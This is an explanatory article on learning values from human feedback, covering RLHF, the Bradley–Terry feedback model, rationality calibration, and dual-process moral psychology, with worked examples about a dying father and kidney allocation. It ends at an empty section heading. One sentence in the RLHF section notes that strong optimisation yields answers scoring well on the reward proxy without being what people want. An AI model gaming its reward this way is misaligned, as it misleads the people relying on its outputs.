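# Learning values from human feedback, and the model of moral judgement it needs

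## How values are learned from human judgements

Human-in-the-loop value alignment means shaping an AI system's behaviour with judgements that people keep supplying while developers build and correct the system. Each judgement is usually small, such as marking the better of two answers to the same question or saying which of two patients should get a treatment first. An algorithm then fits a scoring rule to many such choices, and developers train the system to score well by that rule.

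McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, reviewed 172 papers from the years up to 2023 and found that definitions of "value alignment" varied widely, were often shallow and were sometimes missing. They define it as an ongoing process between humans and autonomous agents that puts abstract values into practice in many contexts, while managing the cognitive limits of both sides and the conflicting demands of different groups. Human cognitive limits are an important part of this definition because nobody observes a value directly. A training method has only people's answers, and to infer values from them it must assume something about how values produce answers. That assumption, stated or implicit, is the method's feedback model.

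### From comparisons to a trained system

The best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), became famous with the release of ChatGPT. It starts from a language model that can already follow instructions. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) divides the rest of the process into four steps: comparison, aggregation, reward modelling and training.

Developers first draw several answers to the same prompt from the model and ask annotators, the people who compare or rate outputs, which is better. Annotators usually compare two answers at a time, though *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning* (Kirk, Bean and colleagues, 2023) describes projects that showed them as many as nine. Comparison is popular because most people find it much easier to recognise the better of two answers than to write a good one. But comparisons discard information. Most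 of the projects Kirk and colleagues surveyed gave annotators no way to say that every answer was bad, so a "chosen" answer may only be the less bad of two bad ones. Even when annotators rate how strongly they prefer an answer, for example on an eight-point scale, developers commonly reduce the rating to a win or loss before training.

When several annotators judge the same pair, developers can combine their answers by taking the majority verdict or by keeping the share of people on each side. The result also depends on whether developers tested annotators against "gold" answers they wrote themselves, measured how far annotators agreed with one another, or dropped people who gave too many unexpected responses. These practices make sense if there is one right answer and disagreement is statistical noise, but much less sense if the annotators are there to represent a population that disagrees.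 Coyne argues that the right procedure depends on which role the annotators have.

Developers then use the combined comparisons to fit a reward model, a learned function that gives each output a score meant to predict human judgement. They usually take a language model and add a small final layer that outputs a single number, as Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes (2025, updated September 2026). For each pair, the fitting procedure computes a penalty, −ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), where r is the score and σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The penalty shrinks as the chosen answer's score rises above the rejected answer's. Once fitted, the reward model can score millions of answers that no person has read.

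In the last step, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score is only a proxy for what people want, so strong optimisation will produce answers that score well without being what people want. To limit this, developers subtract a penalty from the score that grows as the model becomes more different from the version it started as.

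Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same comparisons to achieve the same goal without fitting a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, each measured against a frozen copy of the starting model. Lambert stresses that this still amounts to learning a reward model, since the change in an answer's probability acts as its score. The derivation also uses the same formula for human choice as ordinary RLHF, so DPO has the same feedback model.

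Inverse reinforcement learning, an older, related method, infers a person's goals from their behaviour. Given a record of how someone drives, for instance, it searches for goals that would explain the driving. It needs a feedback model for the same reason. A driver who takes a longer road may like the view or may have missed her turn, and the record of the journey alone doesn't show which.

### Where people still do the judging

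When Kirk and colleagues surveyed the field in 2023, almost every project that trained or tested a model on feedback relied on crowdworkers. That has changed a great deal, mostly because of price. Lambert estimates that in 2026 one human preference judgement costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, while one from a capable language model costs less than a cent.

AI raters now do much of the routine comparing. The approach goes back to constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. People write a list of principles, the "constitution". A language model criticises and rewrites its own answers using those principles, and developers train on the rewritten versions. Then a language model compares pairs of answers, again using principles, and RLHF proceeds as before on those comparisons. In a newer variant, a language model writes a checklist,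 or rubric, for each prompt, with items such as "gives exactly five examples", and another model grades answers against it. Developers often need no rater for mathematics and other subjects where software can check the answer.

Companies still buy human comparisons in bulk. Lambert's chapter on preference data in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes one of the smaller contracts, which was worth about $500,000 and had weekly deliveries over six weeks. Some teams send the hard cases to people and the rest to an AI rater. People also write many of the prompts and work on tasks at the edge of what models can do. Nobody outside the leading companies knows the mix of human and AI judgements behind their latest models, so any claim that human feedback is obsolete, or that it still dominates, is partly guesswork.

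Lambert's rule of thumb for the trade-off is that human data is "high-noise and low-bias" and AI data is the reverse. This is based on experience in training models, not measurement, and the errors described later suggest that "low-bias" is generous to humans. But there is some evidence that AI raters are weakest on contested moral questions. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) compared language models with people on 1,618 real moral dilemmas, each with a record of how human verdicts were spread. The models reproduced the human pattern only where people largely agreed, which is where human labels are least needed, and the match got sharply worse as disagreement grew. The models' written reasons also drew on a narrower set of values than people's did. The study tested models as moral judges, not as raters inside a training pipeline, and used models from 2025 or earlier, so it doesn't show how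 well today's raters do.

Written principles also leave a role for people. Bridgers, replying to a reader on behalf of a forum post's authors, describes a process in which an AI drafts a constitution from human input and people then review it. Their objections can reveal exceptions and trade-offs they didn't mention at first. On this view, people have to stay involved however capable the AI becomes, because the constitution is supposed to represent their values.

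A feedback model is still needed when an AI replaces the human rater, because someone has to decide what the AI's verdicts are evidence of. In constitutional AI, those verdicts are used to train the same kind of reward model as human verdicts are.

### The Bradley–Terry formula

The feedback model in standard RLHF is the Bradley–Terry model. For a choice between answers A and B it gives

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(r(A) − r(B))))

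P(A over B) is the probability that a person picks A. The scores r(A) and r(B) measure how good each answer is by that person's values, and exp raises e, about 2.718, to the power in the brackets. The rationality parameter β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0, the person is equally likely to pick either answer. When β is large enough, the person almost always picks A even if its score is only slightly higher.

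The Bradley–Terry model is the two-option case of the noisy-rational model, also called Boltzmann rationality. In this model, people make random errors, but they choose the better option more often when its advantage is larger. Its defenders like it partly because truly random errors cancel out over many answers.

The formula depends only on the difference between scores, so adding ten points to every answer changes nothing. β appears only as a multiplier of that difference, so a careful judge facing a small gap (β = 2, difference 0.5) has the same choice probabilities as a careless judge facing a large one (β = 0.5, difference 2). The version in Lambert's textbook leaves β out, which is equivalent to setting it to 1 for everybody. DPO papers use the same symbol for the weight on the drift penalty, which is unrelated to how reliable people are.

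Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether to tell her dying father that the family business has failed. Answer A advises her to tell him gently. Answer B advises her to let him die in peace. A hundred people compare the two, once each, and 73 choose A. The best fit is the one that makes P(A over B) equal to 0.73, and solving the formula for the difference gives

β(r(A) − r(B)) = ln(73/27) ≈ 1

where ln is the natural logarithm. So A scores about one point higher than B. The trouble is that quite different groups of people would produce the same 73 answers.

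The formula returns a difference of 1 for each of three different groups. In the first, everyone leans mildly towards A, telling the father, and has a 73% chance of choosing it on any given occasion. In the second, 73 people are firmly for A and 27 are firmly against. In the third, 46 people are firmly for A and the other 54 have no view and toss a coin, so about 27 of them choose A. If the developers had taken the majority verdict, they would have recorded only that A wins and lost even the 73% figure.

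Asking the same people again would help. If they answer afresh, without remembering what they chose before, the groups come apart:

| Group | Choose A the first time | Expected to switch when asked again |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone leans mildly to A | 73 of 100 | about 39 |
| 73 firmly for A, 27 firmly against | 73 of 100 | 0 |
| 46 firmly for A, 54 toss a coin | 73 of 100 | about 27 |

A dataset with one answer from each person contains no trace of these differences, however many people it covers.

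A system trained on the result usually won't preserve the original split, which was about 73% for answer A. According to the derivation in Lambert, the ideal trained model multiplies the starting probability of each answer by exp(r/λ), where r is the answer's score and λ is the weight on the drift penalty. Suppose β is 1, the score difference is 1, and the starting model is equally likely to give either answer. With λ = 1, the trained model's odds of giving answer A are 2.7 to 1, which happens to match the original split. With λ = 0.1, the odds are exp(10) to 1, or about 22,000 to 1, so the chatbot will in effect always advise telling the father.

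Choosing A is probably a good outcome if everybody leans mildly towards it, and almost certainly a good one if half the people have no view, since nobody then wants B. But if 27 people in a hundred firmly oppose A, the system has overridden a large minority on a serious moral question. The fitted score is the same in all three cases, so the developers would need a better feedback model, or data that could support one, to tell which case they are in.

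### Why answers differ

Inconsistent answers can come from at least four sources: random error, systematic error, disagreement between people, and changes of mind. These look alike in comparison data but need to be handled differently.

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that annotators' errors are random. An annotator might misread a line or click the wrong button, but each slip is independent of the next, so collecting more answers reduces the effect of such slips. The model also uses these errors to set the scale of the scores. It assumes that people slip more often when the options are close, so a 73–27 split counts as a small advantage for A and a 99–1 split as a large one. If the 27 sincerely disagree, the inferred size of the advantage is wrong.

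Systematic error has the same direction across answers or across people, so averaging doesn't remove it. Lambert's chapter on preference data lists several kinds found in human comparisons, including preferences for longer answers, certain formatting, good opening lines and flattery. Perhaps answer A in the example was twice as long as answer B. Ten thousand more annotators would then confirm the 73% with great precision, but that figure would still partly reflect a preference for length.

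People can disagree about a moral question without any of them having made a mistake. Some think a dying man is owed the truth, others think he is owed peace, and both groups would give the same answer next week. The dataset behind *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* keeps the whole spread of verdicts on each dilemma, which is the natural way to record disagreement, but much other work does not. Kirk and colleagues reviewed 95 papers and concluded that the field often relies on unsatisfactory assumptions about how stable, universal and objective human preferences are. Assuming that preferences are universal means treating minority verdicts as noise.

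Assuming that a person's judgements are stable rules out the remaining source of inconsistent answers, a change of mind. A woman might choose B in March, sit with her father through his illness, and choose A in June. Both answers were accurate when she gave them, but their average represents a view she never held. Timing can help distinguish changed views from random slips, because slips scatter in both directions while changed views tend to stay changed. This requires asking the same person more than once and recording the dates.

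Some cases are hard to sort this way. An annotator given thirty seconds might choose B because telling the father feels cruel, but given ten minutes might choose A because the father would want to settle his affairs. According to dual-process theory, moral judgements come from a fast, automatic process and a slow, controlled one, which can lead to different judgements. Researchers in this tradition link the fast process with deontological judgements, which follow a rule against harming, and the slow one with utilitarian judgements, which favour the better overall outcome.

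If the theory is right, it is unclear whether the hurried answer was a mistake. It could be a systematic error caused by haste, she could have changed her mind after ten minutes of thought, or both answers could express something she values. *A reinforcement-learning meta-control architecture*, a workshop paper that builds on the theory, takes a view close to the third, that human moral decisions are robust partly because people rely on both moral rules and cost-benefit reasoning. If so, a reward model that treated every rule-based answer as noise around a cost-benefit calculation would discard part of what it was supposed to learn.

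## The view that moral judgement is rational choice plus noise

The simplest way to handle the hurried annotator is to keep treating her as a noisy-rational chooser, with haste as one more source of random error, like boredom or misreading. Defenders of the noisy-rational model don't have to believe that people literally judge this way. They argue that every richer model needs extra assumptions about psychology, which could also be wrong, and that averaging easily deals with random errors.

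### Where the formula comes from

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, derive the formula from the modest premise that people "satisfice", Herbert Simon's term for settling for an option that is good enough instead of finding the best one. They model a satisficing person's choices as worth, on average, some amount ε less than the best available option.

Many patterns of choice fit that one fact. Suppose three treatments are worth 1, 0.5 and 0 to a doctor, and her choices average 0.75, so ε is 0.25. She might choose the best treatment half the time and the middle one half the time, or the best one 75% of the time and the worst one 25% of the time. But both patterns include a claim that there is no evidence for, such as that she never picks the worst treatment. Jeon and colleagues therefore apply the principle of maximum entropy, which selects the most spread-out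 probability distribution that fits the known facts. The result is always the Boltzmann formula, in which an option's probability is proportional to exp(β × its value). For the doctor, it gives probabilities of 61.6%, 26.8% and 11.6%, with β at about 1.7.

The size of ε determines β. The less a person loses on average, the larger her β, and if she does worse than chance, β is negative.

The same formula can also be derived from limits on how much an agent can think. Cundy and Filan (2018), in *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, summarise Ortega and Braun's work on this. An agent that starts out indifferent between its options, and can put only limited effort into finding out which are good, does best by choosing according to the Boltzmann formula. β then measures how much effort it can put in. This describes an annotator paid by the task fairly well.

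Jeon and colleagues show that the formula also covers many kinds of feedback besides comparisons, as long as one can say what else the person could have done and what each option would have led to. Someone who switches off a robot could have let it carry on, so pressing the switch counts as a comparison between stopping now and the rest of the robot's plan. They treat spoken instructions, physical corrections, rewards and punishments in the same way. If a person's responses are independent of one another once her values are fixed, a developer can multiply their probabilities together, with a separate β for each type of feedback.

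In a pairwise comparison, unlike the choice among the doctor's three treatments, ε and the difference in value already determine how often the person picks the worse option, so the maximum-entropy principle isn't needed to find the probabilities. The derivation also gives a separate β for each set of options. A person who loses 0.1 on average on every question would need a β of about 2.2 when the options differ in value by 1, and about 2.8 when they differ by 0.5. Using a single β for every question is therefore an additional assumption.

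More importantly, the maximum-entropy principle applies to everything known about the person. If developers know that annotators prefer longer answers, the model of those annotators has to include that preference. So the argument supports the plain formula only when average quality is all that anyone knows about the people judging, and developers have known more than that about human annotators for some time.

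The formula also handles near-copies of an option badly. Suppose "tell the father gently" and "let him die in peace" are equally good, so that each has a 50% chance of being chosen. Adding a reworded version of the first gives each of the three options a one-third chance, so the chance of telling him rises to two-thirds even though the dilemma hasn't changed. Cundy and Filan acknowledge that the model has a known problem with irrelevant alternatives, which they trace to the economist Gérard Debreu in 1960, but reply that it has still helped explain how people bet and which adverts they look at. Asking annotators to compare answers in pairs mostly avoids the problem, but asking them to rank nine answers does not.

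### Measuring how reliable people are

Developers often leave β at 1 for everyone. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) tested whether β is worth measuring. Ordinary comparisons can't separate β from the difference in value between the options, so they added a calibration phase, in which a person receives a known scoring rule and answers as if it were her own. The best estimate of β is the value that makes her answers most probable. If the options differ by one point and she picks the higher-scoring one 88 times in 100, her β is about 2. A tired colleague who picks it 62 times in 100 has a β of about 0.5.

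Most of the tests used simulated people in a grid of coloured squares, and the system had to learn the score of each colour. It got five answers on each of four calibration rules, then five more to infer an unknown rule. When the simulated people really were noisy-rational, the fitted β did about as well as the true one, and much better than the default of 1 if the people were very noisy.

Overestimating β did far more damage than underestimating it. Suppose a person with good values slips once and picks an option that is worse by one point. If the system assumes β = 1, it gives that slip a probability of 27%, and the true values remain quite plausible. If it assumes β = 5, the probability is 0.7%, so the system will favour different values that explain the slip. Underestimating β does less harm because, when a person makes no mistakes, her true values fit her answers at least as well as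 any others, whatever β the system assumes. In practice, it is safer to assume that people are less reliable than they seem.

The view is better tested on people who aren't noisy-rational. Ghosal and colleagues simulated people with three systematic biases: myopia, or undervaluing later rewards; attending only to the most intense moments of an experience; and optimism, or believing that good outcomes are more likely than they are. Fitting β helped with the first two. The researchers measured success by regret, where 0 means the system did as well as if it had known the true values and 1 means it did no better than chance. For simulated people who were both myopic and focused on intense moments, average regret was 0.37 with the default β, 0.11 with the fitted one, and 0.05 with a perfect model of the bias. The uncertainties were around 0.1, so the difference between the fitted β and the perfect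 model may not be real.

This is a good result for the noisy-rational model. Although the model is wrong, with a well-chosen β it recovered most of what a perfect model would have. When a bias makes someone's answers less informative, a lower β makes the system rely on them less.

But fitting β didn't help with optimism. The best β for an optimist changed a lot from one scoring rule to another, so a β measured in calibration didn't work for other rules. Under strong optimism, no combination of values and β explained the behaviour well, and all the candidate values fitted about equally badly, so the system couldn't identify the true ones. Lowering β only makes the modelled choices more random, so it can't capture errors that consistently lean in one direction.

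Ghosal and colleagues also ran a study with seven human participants, who compared routes and steered through the grid using deliberately slippery controls. Fitting β improved what the system learned from the steering but made little difference for comparisons, where people made few mistakes. Fitting β helped most when the system could choose which kind of feedback to request. Seven people is a very small sample, and comparing two routes across a coloured grid is much easier than comparing two answers about a dying father.

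The harder problem for moral judgement is calibration. Developers could ask an annotator to answer fifty questions by a rule such as "save the most lives" and count her slips, but that would only show how accurately she follows a rule someone gave her. To measure how accurately her quick answers follow her own conscience, they would already need to know what her conscience favours. Ghosal and colleagues admit that how to estimate β well in practice is an open question.

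### How wrong the model can be

If small mistakes about how people judge could lead to huge mistakes about what they value, no simple model would be safe to use. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that, under certain conditions, this can't happen. Their main result is

E‖θ̃ − θ\*‖² ≤ (2/c) · E[KL(π\* ‖ π̃)]

The left side is the average squared distance between the learned values, θ̃, and the true ones, θ\*. On the right, π\* is how people choose given their values, and π̃ is how they would choose under the feedback model. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another, and is zero when they are identical. The average covers the situations that people meet, so errors about situations that never arise do not count.

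Suppose the noisy-rational model predicts, from what annotators really value, that 73% of them will choose to tell the father. If 70% do, the divergence is about 0.002. If haste makes people less likely to tell him and only 40% do, it is about 0.24, so the permitted error in the learned values is about a hundred times larger. The bound is reassuring if the feedback model is nearly right, but it is not evidence that the model is nearly right.

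The constant c measures how sharply people's choices respond to their values, and it depends on the second of two conditions. The first is identifiability, which means that with a correct feedback model, the data would single out one set of values. Hong and colleagues assume this because they regard it as a separate question. The second is strong log-concavity. Roughly, as one value steadily increases, an option that has started to become less likely must not become more likely again. With c at 0.5, the learned error is at most 4 times the divergence, but with c at 0.01 the limit is 200 times, which may be too loose to be useful.

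Log-concavity fails in some ordinary situations. Hong and colleagues describe a three-by-three grid in which moving up is the best choice when a certain reward is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not when it is between 4 and 6. Seeing someone move up is then evidence for two separate ranges of values, so the proof no longer applies.

They also show that, without the condition, a system can get a person's values badly wrong even when its feedback model almost matches that person's behaviour. However small the allowed mismatch, one can construct a person for whom the squared error is more than half the largest possible. The construction changes the person's behaviour only in tiny intervals around the exact actions in the dataset. It needs a continuous range of actions, such as how hard to press a pedal, so it doesn't transfer directly to a choice between two answers. Real people are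 also very unlikely to behave like this.

In tests, the error in the learned values shrank steadily as the feedback model improved. One test used recordings of ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a pad, and the system had to infer where the pad was. People tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. As Hong and colleagues moved the assumed model from near-perfect play towards how these people really played, the system's estimate of the pad's position became more accurate, with no sudden failures. So the noisy-rational model can be a reasonable starting point even if it is somewhat wrong. But the same evidence shows that a better model would give better values, as critics of the noisy-rational model believe.

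### Strength in numbers

The most intuitive argument for the view is that a crowd can be much more reliable than its members. Suppose moral questions have right answers and five annotators each get 70% of them right. If their errors are independent, the majority is right 84% of the time (all five are right 17% of the time, exactly four 36%, and exactly three 31%). With 25 annotators, the majority is right 98% of the time.

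If all the annotators err on the same 30% of questions, the majority is wrong on those questions too, so its accuracy stays at 70% however many annotators there are. Real crowds probably make both shared and independent errors, so the last column of the table gives a mixed case, in which everyone errs together on 20% of questions and each person errs independently on one in eight of the others.

| Annotators | Independent errors | Same errors | Mixed |
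|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 5 | 84% | 70% | 79% |
| 25 | 98% | 70% | 80% |

In the mixed case, going from one annotator to five removes most of the random error. The next twenty add about one percentage point, because the remaining error is shared.

Annotators can agree often because they make the same errors, so developers who treat high agreement as a sign of quality could easily be misled. In this example, two annotators with independent errors give the same answer only 58% of the time, while two with identical errors always agree. No amount of extra data from the crowd with identical errors would improve the results.

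Averaging is still worth doing because it is easy, needs no theory of moral psychology, and reduces every error that people don't share. The noisy-rational model assumes that people share no errors, so whether averaging makes the model good enough for moral questions depends on how much of the error is in fact shared.

### Two systems built on the view

Researchers applied the idea to life-and-death choices before RLHF became famous. The Moral Machine, a website from the MIT Media Lab, showed visitors a self-driving car whose brakes had failed and asked which of two outcomes was better, for example killing three passengers or killing a pedestrian and his dog. In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) used 18,254,285 of these comparisons from 1,303,778 people, about 14 each, to build a system that could make such choices automatically.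 They intended the system as a last resort, for when every technical way of avoiding the crash had failed and the law didn't settle the matter.

The system learns a model of each voter as a list of weights on features such as the number, age and species of the victims. It then combines these models into one. According to *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023), the car scores each option by multiplying its features by the combined weights, and picks the option with the highest score.

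Noothigattu and colleagues used the Thurstone–Mosteller model, which is similar to Bradley–Terry but has random error that follows a bell curve. A voter has an average utility for each outcome, and the utility she feels on a given occasion is that average plus noise. The noise is independent across outcomes and equally large for all of them, so the model assumes that people are as unsure about killing a child as about killing a dog. To explain why combining voters might improve on individual judgement, they quote an earlier argument by Conitzer and colleagues that individuals' moral mistakes are "washed out in the aggregate". This is the averaging argument, which works only if the mistakes are independent.

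The noise assumption also made the choice of voting rule unimportant. Voting rules often disagree, but Noothigattu and colleagues proved that, in their model, the option with the highest average utility is an acceptable winner under any rule that treats voters alike, treats options alike and never penalises an option for gaining support. But in one of their own examples, half the population ranks five options x, u, v, y, w, and the other half ranks them y, w, x, u, v. A points system called the Borda count picks x. If u and v are no longer available, it picks y, although nobody has changed their mind. The combined model can't represent these two firm camps, because it has one average utility for each option and treats everything else as noise around it.

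Critics questioned whether the votes were evidence of what is right. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) points out that if survey dilemmas serve as the benchmark, the score measures how closely an algorithm's decisions match the survey answers, not whether they are right. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) discusses another analysis of the same website, by Kim and colleagues, which assumed that respondents were making utilitarian decisions and inferred how much they valued each kind of victim. The paper objects that vehicles built on such answers would inherit the respondents' biases, which is the shared-error case in the table.

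The second system concerned kidney exchanges, where patients with a willing but incompatible donor trade donors. An algorithm finds the trades, and committees often set its priorities ad hoc. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) tried to get the priorities from the public instead. They first asked 100 online workers what a policy should take into account. The most popular answers were age, health-related behaviour such as drinking, and general health. They then described eight imaginary patients who differed in these respects, and 289 new participants chose between patients in all 28 possible pairs.

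Freedman and colleagues fitted a Bradley–Terry model to the resulting 8,092 choices. The top patient, a 30-year-old light drinker who was otherwise healthy, won 94.0% of comparisons and scored 1. The same patient with skin cancer in remission scored 0.236. A 70-year-old heavy drinker with skin cancer in remission won 6.4% of comparisons and scored 0.003. In this version of the formula, the chance that one patient beats another is her score divided by the sum of both scores, so the model predicts that 81% of people would choose the top patient over the second.

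Fitting one set of scores to everybody from the start assumes more about the participants than the Moral Machine system did, because it treats firm disagreement about whether drinking should matter as noise. Each participant also saw each pair only once, so the survey couldn't show how often people would have changed their answers if asked again.

However, the simulations give some support to defenders of a simple model. Freedman and colleagues used the scores only to break ties between plans that gave the same, maximum number of transplants. Over five simulated years, the overall share of patients matched stayed at about 62%, but the top type of patient now found a match nearly twice as often as the bottom type. The effect fell almost entirely on patients and donors whose blood types made them hard to match. When the researchers replaced the scores with nearly equal ones, from 1 down to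 0.993, in the same order, the results barely changed. The system needed only the right ranking to break ties, and a feedback model can rank eight patients correctly even if it is wrong about much else.

The sizes of the scores are much less trustworthy. As Noothigattu and colleagues objected, if people prefer a young patient to an old one 90% of the time, it doesn't follow that the young patient's life is worth nine times as much. If an exchange used the fitted scores to weigh numbers of lives, four 30-year-olds with cancer in remission, each scoring 0.236, would total 0.944. That is less than one top patient's score, so the algorithm would save that patient instead of the four. Freedman and colleagues refused to use the scores this way, because none of their questions asked anyone to choose between different numbers of patients.

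## The view that the process of judging must be modelled

A kidney exchange that needs only a ranking of eight patients can ignore how people reached their verdicts, but a chatbot must extend people's judgements to cases that no annotator saw. The noisy-rational model has a parameter, β, for how reliable people are, but it doesn't represent what causes their errors. Its critics want a feedback model that also represents how people reach their verdicts. They think that when the hurried annotator changes her answer after more thought, the extra time probably did more than lower her error rate.

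### Automatic settings and manual mode

The psychology behind this view comes mostly from research on moral dilemmas. *Beyond Point-and-Shoot Morality* (Greene, 2013) compares the moral brain to a camera with automatic settings and a manual mode. The automatic settings are gut reactions, which are efficient but inflexible, while the manual mode is conscious, explicit reasoning, which is flexible but inefficient. Greene thinks good moral judgement needs both.

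This is the dual-process theory of moral judgement. Its central claim, as Greene put it in *Dual-process morality and the personal/impersonal distinction* (2009), is that automatic emotional responses drive "characteristically deontological" judgements, while controlled cognitive processes drive "characteristically utilitarian" ones. "Characteristically" means that the labels describe the verdicts, which a person can give without holding any philosophical theory.

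The standard illustration is a pair of trolley cases. In one, a runaway trolley is heading for five workers, and flipping a switch would divert it onto a side track, where it would kill one person. In the other, the only way to save the five is to push someone in front of the trolley. Most people accept flipping the switch, but few accept pushing. According to Greene's theory, controlled reasoning favours saving the five in both cases, but only pushing triggers an automatic aversion to harming someone up close. This would explain both why the verdicts differ and why pushing feels like the harder question. Researchers have tested the theory with brain scans, distracting tasks and patients with brain damage, but still dispute what the results show.

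The pair is a problem for a simple feedback model. Suppose developers describe each case only by the number of deaths, much as the Moral Machine system described crashes by their victims. The two descriptions are then identical, so the model must predict the same split of verdicts for both cases, whatever β is. It can only treat the large, predictable gap between the actual verdicts as noise.

### Valuing actions and valuing outcomes

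Greene's allies also recognise a weakness in his contrast between emotion and cognition. Cushman (2013) points out in *Action, Outcome, and Value* that each of the two processes must involve both. Knowing that five is more than one doesn't move people to act unless they also care about saving more lives. The aversion to pushing can't be pure feeling, because it depends on details that people have to work out first. They condemn a killing more harshly when the killer uses his own bodily force, and when the death is the means of saving others rather than a side effect.

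Cushman therefore proposes a different distinction, between a system that attaches value to actions, such as hitting someone, and one that attaches value to outcomes, such as a broken nose. A person might tell George the truth because lying is wrong, or because deceiving him would hurt him in the end.

He takes the mechanism from reinforcement learning, the same branch of machine learning that supplies the last step of RLHF. The action-based system corresponds to "model-free" learning, which stores a value for each action and adjusts it after every experience. In its simplest form, the rule is

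new value = old value + α × (reward − old value)

where α is the learning rate. Suppose a child starts with a value of 0 for hitting a playmate, each punishment counts as −10, and α is 0.2. The stored value falls to −2 after the first punishment, −3.6 after the second and about −4.9 after the third. The number holds no record of why hitting turned out badly, so it stays the same when hitting would do no harm. Cushman cites a study in which people fired a fake gun at someone or smashed a plastic doll. Their blood vessels tightened more than when they watched someone else do the same things, although they knew that nobody would get hurt.

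The outcome-based system corresponds to "model-based" learning. It learns what leads to what, looks ahead through the possible consequences and favours the action with the best expected result. If someone learns that the doll is plastic, this system can use the fact immediately. But looking ahead takes effort, and quickly becomes impractical when every step could lead to many others.

Crockett (2013), in *Models of morality*, adds a third, "Pavlovian" system, which produces reflexes such as freezing or pulling back when something bad seems likely. She uses it to explain why people more readily accept flipping a switch that drops a large man through a trapdoor in front of the trolley than pushing him there. In both cases he dies and stops the trolley. Children learn that pushing people leads to punishment and distress, but few learn anything similar about switches. Pushing also brings to mind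 screams and gore, which may trigger the reflex to hold back.

Crockett describes how to combine the three systems. Each one gives every option a value, and the sum of each option's values goes into the Boltzmann formula. In a made-up example, the outcome-based system gives acting an advantage of +3 in both cases. For pushing, learned aversion contributes −2.5 and reflex −1.5, so the total is −1 and 27% of people would act. For the trapdoor, the two contribute −0.5 each, so the total is +2 and 88% would act. A noisy-rational model could therefore fit the answers in both cases perfectly, but it would be wrong to read the fitted score as the value of five lives against one, because the score also includes learned aversion and reflex.

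She also suggests that reflexes can interrupt reasoning. People may stop following a line of thought when it reaches something horrible, which she calls pruning. When the switch diverts the trolley onto a side track, the five are saved on one branch of the story and the one dies on another, so a person can turn away from the death and still count the rescue. In the trapdoor case, the rescue comes after the death on the same branch, so a person who stops at the death never reaches the rescue. This would explain why people judge the trapdoor case more harshly than the side track, although in both cases someone flips a switch and one person dies.

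Cushman's and Crockett's accounts help explain the automatic process, but developers can't use them to predict which answer it will favour. Someone whose parents punished every lie might feel an automatic aversion to hiding the truth from a dying father, while someone who has often seen bad news cause distress might feel averse to telling him. Moral condemnation must also involve more than learned aversion, since many people dread public speaking without thinking it wrong.

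### A two-process feedback model

A small feedback model shows what is at stake. It is an illustration of the general idea, not a formula from Cushman or Crockett:

P(A) = λσ(I) + (1 − λ)σ(D)

P(A) is again the probability that an annotator picks answer A. I is her intuitive evaluation of A's advantage over B, and D is her reflective one. The logistic function σ turns I and D each into a probability, as in the Bradley–Terry model. λ is the share of her answers that come from intuition.

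In the example of the dying father, A is telling him and B is letting him die in peace. Suppose telling him feels cruel to the annotator, so I = −2, but on reflection she favours it, so D = +2. Intuition alone would make her pick A 12% of the time, and reflection alone 88%. If she is in a hurry, with λ = 0.8, the probability that she picks A is 0.8 × 0.12 + 0.2 × 0.88, or about 27%. With more time and λ = 0.3, it is about 65%.

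| Annotator | λ | Picks A | Advantage of A in a Bradley–Terry fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurried | 0.8 | 27% | −0.99 |
| Calm | 0.3 | 65% | +0.63 |

The last column assumes β = 1. The inferred value changes sign, although neither of her evaluations has changed. A company might train its chatbot to recommend silence if it paid its annotators by the task, but to recommend telling the truth if it paid them by the hour.

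Collecting more answers doesn't help. With 25 hurried annotators like her, the majority would choose B more than 99% of the time, and with 25 calm ones it would choose A about 94% of the time. If half the answers came from hurried annotators and half from calm ones, 46% would be for A and the fitted advantage would be −0.15. Developers would probably conclude that people hardly care either way, when each annotator has two strong and opposite inclinations.

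Adjusting β doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose her reflective evaluation is her true value. For the hurried annotator to pick the better option only 27% of the time when its true advantage is +2, her β would have to be about −0.5, as if she reliably preferred what she thinks is worse. But on another question, where intuition and reflection both give A an advantage of +2, she would pick A 88% of the time however rushed she was. That implies a β of 1, so no single β fits both questions. Ghosal and colleagues' simulated optimists posed much the same difficulty.

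The illustration assumes that each answer comes from one process or the other, whereas Crockett's approach blends the processes within every answer. If the evaluations are weighted by λ and added before σ is applied, the hurried annotator picks A 23% of the time and the calm one 69%, so the sign still changes. The two versions differ more when the evaluations are stronger. With I = −6 and D = +6, a hurried annotator who switches between processes picks A 20% of the time, but one who blends them picks it only 3% of the time. A developer who chose the wrong version could therefore badly misjudge how conflicted people are.

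The bigger practical obstacle is λ. Guglielmo (2015), in *Moral judgment as information processing*, objects that Greene's theory can't predict which cases will set off which process, and λ is meant to capture that. λ may also vary with the subject matter. Lockwood, Klein-Flügge and colleagues (2020), in *Model-free decision making is prioritized when learning to avoid harming others*, found that people rely more on model-free learning when trying to avoid harming others than when trying to avoid harming themselves. It is also unclear whether ordinary feedback data could ever reveal λ, I and D separately, and the formula doesn't settle which evaluation should count as the annotator's value.

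### When a known bias is useful

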